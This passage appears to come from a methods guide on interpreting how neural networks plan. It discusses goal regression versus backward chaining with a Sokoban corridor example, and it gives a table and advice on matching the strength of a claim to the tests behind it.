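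Mao and colleagues give conditions under which a planner can safely ignore some facts. In their Blocks World example, described earlier, the robot has to clear A before emptying its hand, because clearing A may fill the hand again. It can ignore that A is on B while it clears A, because the best way to clear A doesn't move A, but it has to keep A clear while it empties its hand. For some problems no order of preconditions works, so a search that achieves them one at a time can miss a solution. Mao and colleagues expect small networks to have particular trouble with limited resources, such as free space or carrying capacity.

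Sokoban is hard because free space is limited, but the Sokoban network plans each box's route largely separately. On easy levels, these routes can look like the output of full regression because each box's best route is also part of the best overall plan.

A level in which two good routes conflict can distinguish full regression from a backward step that follows one box at a time. Suppose a dead-end corridor one square wide has squares numbered 1 to 5, with the opening at 1. One box belongs on square 3 and another on square 5. If the box for square 3 goes first, it blocks the other. Full regression finds the right order by working back from the position with both boxes in place. The last push can't have put a box on square 5, because the agent would have had to stand on square 3, where the other box already is. The last push must therefore be the one onto square 3. A backward step that follows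 one box at a time finds a correct route for each box but doesn't determine which box should go first.

A network that chooses the right order doesn't prove it is doing full regression, because a rule such as "fill the farthest target first" gives the same order. The researcher also needs levels where that rule fails, and a comparison level where the first box's target is outside the corridor. If the network takes the conflict into account, moving the target there should change its representation of which box goes first. Success on levels where the boxes never get in each other's way doesn't help distinguish regression from the simpler rule.

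### Wording a claim

A claim about a network should match the test behind it. The table gives the strongest wording that some common results support.

| Result | Supported claim | Unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| A probe finds a later step in the activations, and controls rule out the raw input | the activations contain information about the later step | the network uses a plan |
| Changing the represented step changes the action as predicted, and control edits don't | the network uses the represented step | the network found the step by searching |
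| Steps near the goal appear first | the information appears in order from the goal | the network uses goal regression rather than value spreading |
| The network follows single parents from the goal, and swaps confirm it | backward chaining | search among alternatives |
| The network represents several predecessors and rejects some | backward search on these problems | full goal regression, unless tests also cover joint preconditions and delete effects |
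| Routes grow from both ends | growth from both ends | bidirectional search with a meeting test |

A claim should also state which network and kind of problem the researchers tested, how large the problems were, and what share of the cases the proposed mechanism explained. If they compared the mechanism with only one rival, the claim should name that rival. "The network plans backward, not forward" is too strong if nobody tested for merged reachability sets. A better claim is that the results fit backward chaining and don't fit a forward search that takes one step per layer.

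Claims that a network is "optimal" or "complete", or that it "always" does something, need a proof about the weights. Without one, a researcher can report how often the network found a shortest path and on which problems. A mechanism that is only partial should also be described that way. Taufeeque and colleagues, for example, say that their network's kernels represent "part of a learned transition model", because the kernels encode how a move changes a position but not everything that determines whether the move is possible.

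The tree network, a six-layer transformer, traces parents from the goal for up to five edges on new 16-node trees with the edges listed from the leaves up. Replacing an attention head's output with its output on another tree hardly changes performance at these distances, as long as the head should have reached the same node in both trees. Every node has at most one parent, so the experiment doesn't show whether the network can choose between predecessors, and saying that it "plans by searching backward" would claim too much.
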